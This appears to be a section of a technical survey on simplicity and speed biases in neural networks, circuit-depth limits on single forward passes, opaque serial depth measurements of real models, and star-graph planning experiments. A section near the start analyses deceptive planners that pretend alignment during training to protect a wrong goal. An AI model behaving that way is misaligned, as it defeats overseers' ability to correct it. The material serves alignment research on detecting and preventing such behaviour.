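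Attempts to make a speed penalty carry over from the outer training process to an inner search have mostly failed. One proposal allows each gate in a circuit to feed only one other gate. Subtasks then can't share any parts, so each part has to be minimal for its own subtask, and the guarantee appears to carry over. But the circuit has to recompute an intermediate result each time the result is needed, and it probably loses most of its ability to generalise. Another proposal gives the model a tool for testing candidate policies at a reduced penalty, so that most of the remaining penalty comes from running the policy it chooses. But a model could disguise other computation as tests to get the reduced penalty.

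### Speed costs and complexity costs of deception

A deceptive planner has the wrong goal, works out that training would change this goal if its behaviour gave it away, and behaves well for that reason. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three designs:

- An honest planner stores something close to the training objective and pursues it directly.
- A slow deceiver stores only a very simple goal. In every episode it works out afresh that it should do well in training and what doing well involves.
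- A fast deceiver stores both goals and checks whether it is still in training.

The fast deceiver is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest planner, so training favours the planner on both length and speed. The slow deceiver has a shorter program but a longer running time, so whether training favours it depends on how much weight length gets relative to speed. The post's guess is that storing a fact is usually more efficient than working it out again, because working it out means considering wrong answers too.

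This guess looks doubtful under the formal speed priors. Filan and colleagues' variant penalises each doubling of running time by one bit. If the honest planner's goal takes ten extra bits to store, this prior favours storing it only if working it out would make the program more than 1,000 times slower. With Schmidhuber's original, the factor is about a million. The argument therefore needs a much heavier penalty on time or a tight cap. The post suggests a cap in which training starts with very few steps per action and adds more only until the system performs well, which leaves the slow deceiver no time for its extra reasoning. This stops working if the system can remember its conclusions from one episode to the next.

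Even if a time penalty works, it only rules out deception. The "honest" planner in this comparison may still be pursuing a proxy that fails outside training, which the post calls very worrying. Time penalties may also make proxies more common among planners.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much extra computation a deceptive model needs and how many weights a simpler goal saves. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If a deceptive model takes ten steps to decide to play along with training before it can start on the task, it uses about 0.1 per cent of its computation on that decision. The saving from a simpler goal looks much smaller. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as "honesty", each concept takes about a million weights, or 0.0001 per cent of the total.

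A deceptive model's simpler goal probably saves few weights, because the model needs to understand honesty too. It saves only on the weights needed to point to one concept rather than another as the goal. Carlsmith estimates that choosing among 2^50 concepts takes about 50 bits, and so perhaps 50 weights. Carlsmith concludes that the slowdown from deception probably outweighs the gain in simplicity.

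The comparison holds only if losing 0.1 per cent of the steps reduces performance more than losing 0.0001 per cent of the weights, which is true only if the network needs the steps. If the task takes 3,000 serial steps and 10,000 are available, using ten more does not reduce performance. Carlsmith notes that the reasoning might also run in parallel with useful work, and that both effects could easily be too small to affect the outcome of training.

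### Simplicity bias in real networks

The evidence for a bias towards simplicity is much stronger than the evidence for one towards speed. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied small networks that take seven bits as input and give one bit as output. There are 128 possible inputs, and so 2^128 possible functions. The researchers set the weights at random millions of times and recorded the resulting functions. A few simple functions came up repeatedly, whereas the same one would almost never have turned up twice if all functions were equally likely. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, measured by how far a compression algorithm could shrink the list of its 128 outputs.

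The bias of random weights towards simple functions persists through training. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues accurately predicted which functions ordinary training finds by combining each function's probability under random weights with how well it fits the data. The bias was strong enough to offset the far greater number of complicated functions. When the researchers weakened it by starting from larger random weights, the networks generalised worse on simple targets.

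The bias towards simple functions also depends on the network's design. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) studied untrained networks and traced the bias to particular components, including the common rule that replaces negative totals with zero. With other components, a network can favour complicated functions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a more philosophical objection to Mingard and colleagues' explanation. Any predictor favours whatever is short in some description language, so the claim that networks favour simple functions means little unless it specifies the language.

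Simple functions are also quicker to learn. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) considers the 256 ways to give four objects, such as a blue box and a red circle, a two-bit label each. In the most orderly labellings, one bit stands for colour and the other for shape. Networks trained separately on every labelling favoured the simpler ones, which the paper links to how quickly networks learn them. A function that is quick to learn needn't be quick to run, though, and people sometimes conflate the two when arguing about speed.

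### When easy features crowd out better ones

Simplicity bias often leads networks to rely on shortcuts. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to give the right label. When the researchers shuffled the digits and left the photographs unchanged, accuracy fell to about chance. The networks had ignored the photographs, although the same kind of network can learn to tell cars from trucks when trained on photographs alone.

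A network may even rely on an easily accessible feature instead of a more predictive one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, independently varied how well each of two features predicted the label and how accessible each was to the network. Linear models mostly relied on the more predictive feature, but adding a single hidden layer produced a bias towards the more accessible one.

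More data can reverse the preference. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as minimising the length of a message that describes a rule and then lists the corrections it needs. Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of corrections per example, while a better rule takes 1,050 bits and needs 0.1. The better rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but needs 0.4 fewer bits of corrections per example, so it gives the shorter message after 2,500 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple features to complex ones in the order the theory predicts. More data would never displace a shortcut that predicts perfectly, because it needs no corrections.

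This evidence makes it more plausible that a network would learn "red" when its designers meant "door". It is weaker evidence that networks prefer heuristics to search, because recognising a digit and recognising a truck are both single-pass pattern recognition and don't involve comparing plans.

### Short to describe or shallow to compute

Most functions that count as simple in these experiments are short to describe and take few serial steps to compute. In the experiments with random weights, the simplicity bias can't be a bias toward fewer steps, because every function runs through the same few layers.

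The shortcut experiments point more towards shallowness. In some of their tests, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. By this measure, a line divided into 1,024 bands that alternate between two classes is complicated, because its boundary has over a thousand pieces, even though "alternate 1,024 times" is a very short description. A network with one hidden layer needs roughly one unit for each edge between bands, while a deep network can manage with a few units per layer by folding the line in half ten times in succession.

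*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) provides more direct evidence. When two features predicted the label equally well, networks preferred the one that a linear readout could already recover from the untrained network. In later experiments, Hermann and colleagues passed some features through extra layers of random processing, and networks tended to neglect these in favour of features that had passed through fewer. A feature that takes fewer layers to extract therefore has an advantage, even when the network has layers to spare. This advantage is the closest these experiments come to showing a built-in preference for less computation, but it may only reflect which features training finds first. In that case, it should fade with longer training or more data, whereas a built-in preference would not.

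In an ordinary transformer, a procedure's length and running time are also hard to separate because every layer has its own weights. A procedure that repeats one step ten times needs ten copies of that step, in ten layers, so a bias towards fewer weights is partly a bias towards fewer steps. A looped network can repeat the step without extra weights, so loops should make short, slow procedures such as search relatively easier to learn. Training matched networks with and without loops, on tasks that can be solved by either a large lookup table or one step repeated many times, would help separate the two biases.

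Recent theory fits this picture. Bushnaq's *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, an early sketch, proposes that an idealised form of learning on recurrent networks amounts to Solomonoff's method restricted to programs of limited length, running time and memory. Among programs that run within the time limit, shorter ones have the advantage. Bushnaq's later *From SLT to AIT* (2025) derives a bound on this kind of learning's prediction errors that also holds for data unlike the training data. Its results concern idealised learning, which considers all possible weight settings at once, while real training has to reach a solution by small steps. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) equates the size of the smallest weights that perform a task with the length of the shortest program that performs it. This bears on Vendrov's objection that a preference for small weights isn't a preference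 for short programs.

### Networks that pay for each step

Designers can also impose a price directly. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network repeat its computation on an input as many times as it chose. After each step, the network produces a halting score between 0 and 1, and it stops when the scores add up to almost 1. With scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, it stops after the third step. The last score counts only for the remainder, 0.2, and the output is an average of the three steps with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Training then minimises

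task loss + τ × (number of steps + remainder)

The bracket, here 3 + 0.2, is the ponder cost, and τ sets its weight in the loss. The remainder matters because the step count changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Raising the scores on the early steps shrinks the remainder smoothly until the last step is no longer necessary. Roughly, the network learns to keep an extra step if that step reduces the task loss by more than τ.

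Graves tested this on parity, where a network must determine whether a list of up to 64 numbers contains an odd number of ones. With a single step per input, networks got almost 40 per cent of cases wrong. When they could take more steps with a small penalty for each, errors fell below 5 per cent. On text from Wikipedia, the extra steps hardly improved predictions, but the network used more of them at the ends of words and sentences, where the next character is harder to predict. Despite the penalty, the networks learned to take more serial steps when this reduced their errors enough.

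Results were sensitive to τ, the penalty per step, and a good value was hard to find. PonderNet, a 2021 successor by Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, instead penalised deviation from a preset distribution of stopping times, which discourages stopping too early as well as too late. After training on parity problems with up to 48 non-zero numbers, PonderNet solved nearly all of the test problems with 49 to 96, while Graves's method did no better than chance.

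## How much serial work fits in one forward pass

Graves's networks did better at parity when they could take several steps in a row, but parity doesn't require serial steps like these. A wide enough network can count all the ones at once and then check whether the total is odd, which takes the same few layers for a list of any length. So the obvious method for a task can use many more serial steps than the task needs. Whether planning fits into a forward pass depends on the fewest serial steps any working method needs, and complexity theory offers a way to measure that.

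### Circuit depth

A circuit is made of gates that can do logic or arithmetic. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate has its own processor, the depth is also the time the circuit takes to run. A circuit that adds 1,024 numbers two at a time has a size of 1,023 but can have a depth of only 10, because the first round of additions leaves 512 sums, the second leaves 256, and so on.

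The depth of a task is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that performs it. "Reasonable" usually means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³, which rules out giant lookup tables. Brown-Cohen and colleagues favour this measure partly because it avoids disputes about what counts as a layer.

Theorists sort tasks into classes by the depth and the kind of gates they need. Each class in this table contains the ones above it:

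| Class | Gates | Depth | A task in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Fixed | Does a list contain a one? |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that count their inputs | Fixed | Does it contain more ones than zeros? |
| NC¹ | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Grows with log n | Where do five cards end up after n shuffles? |
| P | Any of these | Up to a fixed power of n | What is the best policy in a world with chance events? |

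Theorists have proved that the TC⁰ task is outside AC⁰. They believe, but have not proved, that each of the last two tasks is outside the class listed above it.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that TC⁰ circuits can do anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do in one pass. An attention step mostly adds up information from many positions, and counting gates can add any number of short numbers in a fixed number of rounds. The circuit can therefore reproduce each layer in a fixed number of rounds, and a longer text makes it wider but no deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as parallel as the transformer has a similar limit, which would mean that the parallelism that makes these models practical to train at large scale also restricts what they can compute.

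The proof assumes that the length in bits of each number inside the network grows only with log n. That is enough to label every position in the text. For example, 11 bits can label all 2,048 positions in GPT-3's input, and 20 bits can label about a million. With unlimited precision, a transformer could in theory run any program, but real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number, which is less than the proof allows once texts are long enough. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to levels of precision far beyond anything practical, so a real model is unlikely to get around it by using more precision.

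A bigger caveat is that the theorem is about texts that grow without bound while the number of layers stays the same. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is short. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, and many models have more than 20 layers, so a method whose depth grows with log n might fit into one pass even over a text of a million tokens.

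In a later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer whose number of layers grows with log n can track any machine with a fixed number of states through n inputs, and can tell whether a path connects two points in a graph. If the usual conjectures hold, no fixed number of layers is enough for either task at every length. But doubling the length of the text requires only a constant number of extra layers.

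### What written steps add

Chain of thought removes the limit on depth, as Li, Liu and colleagues showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). To run a circuit of 500 gates, the model writes 500 tokens, one for each gate. Each pass looks up one gate's inputs, computes its value and writes down the result. The circuit can therefore be up to 500 gates deep.

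The gain depends on how many steps the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that, for an input of length n, a number of steps proportional to log n adds little. A number proportional to n is enough to simulate any finite-state machine. If the number can be any polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P.

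These results show that suitable weights exist. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, instead ask what an already trained model can do without its chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size can reach. They prove that a model can't exceed this ceiling, however it was trained, if its chain is replaced with something that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens or a repeat of the question.

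Erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, which fits the idea that the last pass only has to read off an answer that the chain already contains. The drop doesn't show that the problems need more serial steps than one pass allows, because the models had learned to rely on a chain. Nobody knows how accurately a model could solve these problems in one pass.

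### The conjectures behind the limits

The claim that fixed-depth transformers can't track five cards through any number of shuffles rests on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, because TC⁰ circuits that could do this could do everything in NC¹. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the conjecture as widely believed but unproven. Other limits need only weaker conjectures. For instance, Merrill and Sabharwal's result that transformers can't solve every system of linear equations assumes that TC⁰ differs from P.

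Most researchers believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but such agreement is less reassuring than it used to be. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a popular conjecture about how long it takes to satisfy a list of logical constraints. However, the new algorithm is only slightly faster than exponential time. It would be far more surprising if TC⁰ equalled NC¹, because every circuit of logarithmic depth could then shrink to a fixed depth without becoming unreasonably large.

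A proof of the conjecture doesn't seem close either. In November 2026 AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of arithmetic circuits, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) thinks the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Scott Aaronson (2026) noted that the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October didn't even include a proof that some extremely hard problems, far beyond anything in P, need circuits of more than polynomial size.

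### Planning with chance events

One of the limits that Merrill and Sabharwal list, on planning, doesn't depend on any conjecture. The problem is to decide, from a description of the available actions and their effects, whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal. In its general form, this is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and theorists have proved that such problems are outside TC⁰. But we can learn little from this about forward passes in particular, because the shortest plan can be exponentially long, so a chain of thought of any practical length would probably fail too.

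Planning in a Markov decision process is a better test. In this standard model of decisions under uncertainty, each action leads to various states with known probabilities and earns some reward. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. An ordinary computer can find this policy in a reasonable time, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem is as hard as anything in P, so a low-depth circuit for it would give low-depth circuits for every problem in P. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this result as a reason to expect a network with limited depth to struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

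However, the same 1987 paper shows that parallel methods can solve the problem very fast when the outcome of every action is certain, as it is in mazes like those in the earlier examples.

### Doubling the reach

Suppose a text lists 1,000 railway stations, gives the next stop after each, and asks where a traveller will be after 16 stops. Following the line one link at a time takes 16 lookups in a row. A faster method looks up the stop after next for every station at once, which gives each station a link two stops ahead. Repeating this with the new links gives links of 4, 8 and then 16 stops, so the answer takes four rounds instead of 16 lookups in a row. Ten rounds reach 1,024 stops.

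The shallow method takes 4,000 lookups instead of 16, but a forward pass can do that many because an attention step performs lookups at every position at once. Each layer could in principle do one round.

This is harder in real language models. Their attention covers only earlier text, so at one station's entry the model can't look up a station that comes later in the list. In many models, most layers also attend only to nearby text. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, but in 22 of them attention reaches back only 512 tokens. If the stations are scattered over a much longer text, only the other four layers can look up any of them directly, and four rounds of doubling reach 16 stops.

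A similar method works for a maze with junctions. The network would mark every pair of squares that are one move apart. In each round, it would then mark squares A and C as connected if some square B connects to both. Four rounds find every pair within 16 moves, and keeping distances instead of marks gives the length of the shortest route. In a maze of 100 squares, each round checks 10,000 pairs with 100 possible midpoints each:

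| Method | Rounds for 16 moves | Checks in total |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out from the start, one move per round | 16 | About 6,400 |
| Double the reach each round | 4 | About 4,000,000 |

Neither method traces the routes one by one, so ten two-way junctions in a row don't require 1,024 calculations. Choosing the best midpoint means comparing partial routes, so doubling arguably counts as search under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition. A network could therefore plan a fairly long route in a few layers, though width would be the main obstacle.

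Chance events make the method impractical because the best second move depends on where the first one lands. If a slippery floor can send the agent to any of three squares, and each square offers four moves, there are 4³ = 64 ways to plan the second move. A link two moves long would have to cover all of them, and the number grows very quickly as the links get longer. The planner can instead work backwards from the end, one move per round, which takes 16 rounds for 16 moves. So even with chance events, a network with a fixed number of layers can still plan, but only a limited number of moves ahead.

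### Shortcuts that training finds

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied methods of this kind in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, such as a light switch with the states "on" and "off", in which each input moves it from one state to another. Each input can be written as a small table that gives the new state for every old one, and two neighbouring tables can be merged into one. Tracking the automaton through T inputs one at a time takes T steps, but merging the tables in pairs takes only about log₂ T rounds, or 10 rounds for 1,000 inputs.

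Liu, Ash and colleagues used this idea to prove that a transformer can track any automaton through T inputs if its number of layers grows with log T. For a large family of automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with T. This family includes the light switch, because counting the flips is enough, but it doesn't include the five cards unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.

Ordinary training can also find shallow solutions. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers on 19 tasks of this kind, and shallow networks often became almost perfectly accurate on new sequences like those in training, but failed on sequences that were longer or had a different mix of inputs. For example, if a light switch receives 40 random inputs, half of them flips on average, the number of flips is nearly always between 10 and 30. A network can learn which of these totals mean "on" without learning what to do with 38.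 A network that changes its state at every flip can handle 38 as well.

The shortcuts in the proofs are correct on every input up to the length they are built for, so shallowness doesn't make the failures inevitable. They occur because the network learned a solution that only had to be right on the training sequences. Liu, Ash and colleagues largely prevented them by training the transformer to write out the state after each input and to attend mainly to recent tokens. This restored the step-by-step method but lost the saving in depth. These results give some support to the suspicion that limited serial computation favours rules that break outside training, although the tasks involve tracking a state rather than choosing between plans.

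The five-card problem probably has no fixed-depth shortcut. He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, on sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements drawn from a set of 60, so a random guess is right one time in 60. Models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased those results. Models that had to answer immediately did well only on short sequences, though with more layers they could handle longer ones before their accuracy collapsed.

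### Measuring depth in real models

Theorems about unlimited input lengths don't give a figure for any particular model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore defined opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens, so the figure covers one forward pass. Each gate in their definition takes at most two numbers, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, compared with a fixed number in TC⁰.

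Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is usually intractable, so researchers count the steps in a circuit known to work, which gives an upper bound on the depth. This bound can be loose. For one small network with two hidden layers, the bound is 9 but the true depth is 1. The network has only one input, so it computes a piecewise linear function of one number, and the definition of depth allows any such function as a single gate. Networks with thousands of inputs are harder to reduce this way, but nobody knows how far their true depth is below the bound.

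For Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, the bound for a text of T tokens is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

At the model's full context length of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 11,662. At 1,024 tokens it is 11,522, so making the text 128 times as long adds about 1 per cent. The bound on depth for Gemma 3 1B at its full context length is 4,490, so the larger model has 27 times as many weights but a bound only 2.6 times as high.

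These steps are much smaller than steps of reasoning. The bound of 4,490 steps covers 26 layers, or about 170 steps per layer, and most of them are ordinary arithmetic. Adding up 1,152 products in pairs, which the model does several times in each layer, takes 11 steps. The doubling method would need at least one layer for each round, so a bound in the thousands allows a few dozen rounds of planning at most.

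The bound also depends heavily on the rules for counting. In November 2026, Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a version in which a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. One gate can then do work that previously took several, such as multiplying two inputs by their weights, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of 4,490. An automatic tool by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives 5,728 for the same model. Comparisons between models therefore mean little unless the same method produced both figures.

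Sheffield and colleagues also set stricter rules for what counts as readable. The outputs must be tokens that the model first learned from material people can understand, such as text or code, and developers must not have added new kinds of output or repurposed the tokens to carry hidden data. But a chain of thought that turns into gibberish during later training still counts as readable, because Sheffield and colleagues wanted a measure that developers can calculate before training starts.

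By this measure, depth across open models rises roughly as the number of active weights to the power of 0.26. A model with 16 times as many active weights (those used in a pass) is therefore only about twice as deep. If training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years. Among open models that write out a chain of thought, they found none with a depth above 17,000.

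DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth, one of the highest figures, is partly an artefact. The model repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 steps. This routine has no learned weights and can't do any planning, and Sheffield and colleagues treat the result as a flaw in their definition. Without the routine, the longest remaining path is 25 per cent shorter.

Design changes can increase depth much faster than scaling does. A looped transformer that runs all its layers k times has k times the depth. A model that feeds its internal state back into its first layer for 1,000 steps, without turning that state into tokens, has 1,000 times the depth.

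The serial depth of Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma depends on whether people can read its intermediate states. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the candidate tokens. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) put the depth at up to 608,016 if people can't read these states, which is 28.6 times the 21,235 they calculated for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model it is based on. If people can read them, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B.

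Engels and colleagues have some evidence for the lower figure. They restricted the blend at each position to its few most likely tokens, and the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. Most of the tokens with a probability above 3 per cent were guesses at the final text or close to it. They concede that the argument isn't conclusive. Even the higher figure is a worst case. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would make its depth about a third of that figure.

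All these calculations use only the network's design, so a copy of Gemma 3 27B with random weights has the same bound of 11,662 steps as the trained model, even though it can't plan or even write a sentence. Training determines how many of those steps, if any, the network uses to compare plans.

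## Training experiments on when networks learn to plan

To test whether a network learns to use the steps of a forward pass for planning, researchers need a task that rules of thumb can't solve and that takes a known number of steps. Many recent experiments use the star graph, in which several branches of equal length meet at a central point.

### The star graph

Suppose the centre is point 7 and the branches are 7–3–9–4, 7–5–1–8 and 7–2–6–0. The network doesn't see the branches, only a shuffled list of links:

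1–8, 7–2, 9–4, 7–3, 5–1, 2–6, 3–9, 6–0, 7–5

The network also receives the start, 7, and the goal, 8, and must output the first point on the way, which is 5. Because the goal is part of the input, the task tests the network's method, not what goal it has learned.

Points 2, 3 and 5 each have one link to the centre, 7, and one link outward, and each begins a branch of the same length. The numbers are random labels that change with every graph, so nothing near the centre shows that 5 is right. A network that uses only the links around 7 can narrow the answer to these three points, but then it has to guess.

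The easiest method is to work backwards from the goal. The only link from 8 leads to 1, the other link from 1 leads to 5, and 5 is next to the centre. This takes three steps, one per link, although the third only confirms the answer. Working backwards involves no choices, so a network can find the plan without search, whereas a network that worked forwards would have to follow all three branches at once.

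### A shortcut in next-token training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They trained networks to write out the whole route, such as 7, 5, 1, 8. The networks included a small transformer, a pretrained language model (GPT-2 Large) and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. With up to 200,000 training examples, the networks learned to reproduce the training routes perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the right branch no more often than chance.

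The cause was a standard feature of training, in which a language model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, not from its own guesses. When the network has to predict 1, 5 is already in its input, so it only has to find the link that leads on from 5. Following links in this way gives every point after the first without any planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. To check that the networks relied on it, the researchers gave them the first point of a randomly chosen branch. The networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

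Once a network has this shortcut, only predicting the first point can still train it to plan, and partial progress on that prediction is not rewarded. If a branch has five links, a network that correctly traces three of them back from the goal still has to guess the first point. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training must therefore find the right operation for every step at once. With ten candidate operations per step, there are 1,000 combinations for three steps and 100,000 for five.

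They also blocked the shortcut by replacing the earlier points of the answer with blanks during training. In most cases the networks then couldn't learn even the training examples. But some networks solved the easier graphs, and learned the points near the goal first. Networks that wrote the route in reverse, from the goal to the centre, needed only one lookup for each point and did much better.

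In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the network the same but changed what it was trained to predict. On star graphs with two branches, the network trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, which is chance, however many examples it was trained on. When it was also trained to predict the token after next, it reached 100 per cent with 500,000 examples. Both versions produced one token at a time in the test, with the same computation per pass, so a shortage of computation can't explain why the first did no better than chance.

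The shortcut doesn't fully explain the failure either. Huang and colleagues also used a tree that forks at every point, so seeing the earlier points doesn't reveal the next one. On this tree, ordinary training improved with more data or a larger network, but predicting extra tokens still worked better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that requires setting each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions holds, ordinary training reached 10 per cent accuracy. Predicting seven tokens at a time raised this to 87 per cent.

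Chance also affects whether a network learns to plan. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. These models can solve star graphs almost perfectly, but training was unstable across eight runs that differed only in their random seeds. A run that didn't find the backward route early could end up guessing.

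### A mix of easy and hard graphs

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) got much better results by changing the training examples. The network had to name the next point on a route to the goal in graphs with up to 41 points, one-way links and many possible shapes. An example's difficulty depends on its lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network has to trace before it can tell the right branch from a wrong one.

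Graphs with randomly placed links nearly always have a lookahead of one or two. A network trained on such graphs did badly at a lookahead of five, although some of its training examples were that hard. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a training set with equal shares of every lookahead up to 20 and designed the graphs so that heuristics wouldn't help. After 883 million examples, a transformer with six layers was almost perfect on new graphs. With only six layers, it couldn't have covered 20 steps by taking one step per layer. It merged shorter routes into longer ones, much like the doubling method for railway stations.

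The network probably learned to look ahead because its training included easy examples. A network that can look one step ahead solves the easiest graphs, and looking two steps ahead takes only one more round of the same operation. Each improvement therefore reduces the error, which doesn't happen when every example needs five steps. However, after training on lookaheads of up to 12, the network could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

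As the maximum graph size grew, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero, and larger networks didn't help. Having the network write out a search step by step made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs still caused difficulty.

Training on a narrow range of graphs can produce heuristics even where planning is easy. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) trained two-layer transformers to identify which points in a random 20-point graph are connected. They were almost perfect on new random graphs, but almost never got a whole graph right when it was made of two separate chains of ten points. The chains need many steps, but the networks also failed on graphs made of two groups of ten in which every point links directly to all the others in its group. These graphs need only one step, so the failures on them weren't due to a lack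 of depth.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, connects these results to the original star graph. Networks could learn to solve small star graphs with ordinary next-token training after any of several minor changes, such as mixing branches of different lengths, hiding some of the earlier points, or asking for routes to points partway along a branch. Frydenlund argues that these changes work by giving the network smaller versions of the full task, so training doesn't need to block the shortcut. However, none of the changes worked reliably on larger graphs.

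Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty is about planning. In one test, the network had to begin by listing the first point of every branch alongside its end point, which involves no choice of branch. It could find and sort the points but usually couldn't match them. It failed to learn how to follow a chain of links. Frydenlund therefore warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for other kinds of search.

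### How many steps training discovers

Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks had failed completely, while the network that Saparov and colleagues trained could look at least 15 steps ahead. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tested whether the easy examples explained the difference in *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026). They trained each network on star graphs of a single depth, where depth is the number of links from the centre to the end of a branch. Each network had to name only the first point, so the Clever Hans shortcut wasn't available.

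They started at depth 3, because at depth 2 the answer is right next to the goal. If a network succeeded, they began again from its original weights at depth 4, and so on. The graphs had 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches. To compare results fairly, they converted accuracy into a skill score, where k is the number of branches:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A skill of 0 means chance accuracy and 1 means perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70 per cent gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A network passed a depth if, for at least one number of branches, it beat chance by a margin that guessing would produce at most once in 100,000 tests.

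| Model | Training examples per task | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None, but three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The first model started from random weights. The others were pretrained language models, and all except GPT-5.4 received further training on the task (fine-tuning). OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues put examples in its prompt and turned off its hidden reasoning. GPT-5.4's average skill was 0.82 at depth 5 and 0.63 at depth 6. It beat chance at depth 7 but not at depth 8. Without the examples, it reached only depth 5.

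The models had very different amounts of training on the task, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. GPT-4o was trained on only 100 examples and might have managed more steps with more training. Xu and colleagues treat seven steps as a lower bound for GPT-5.4 because fine-tuning did at least as well as examples in the prompt for every other model. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and there seem to be no star-graph results for newer models.

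Learning usually happened in two stages. The network first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, a local rule that takes little computation and is right one time in k. It stayed at that level for a while. In successful runs, accuracy on new graphs then jumped almost directly to 100%. In failed runs, the network memorised the training graphs, so its error on them kept falling while accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance. With ten branches, the small transformer didn't complete the first stage.

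Networks could use a strategy they had already learned on deeper graphs than those on which they could learn it from scratch. Language models trained directly on graphs of depth 6, 7 or 8 never did better than guessing. But the best models trained at depth 5 beat chance at depths of up to 8 with no further training, though less reliably as depth increased. When they failed, they often named a point on the correct branch that was too far from the centre, as if they had traced back from the goal but stopped too soon.

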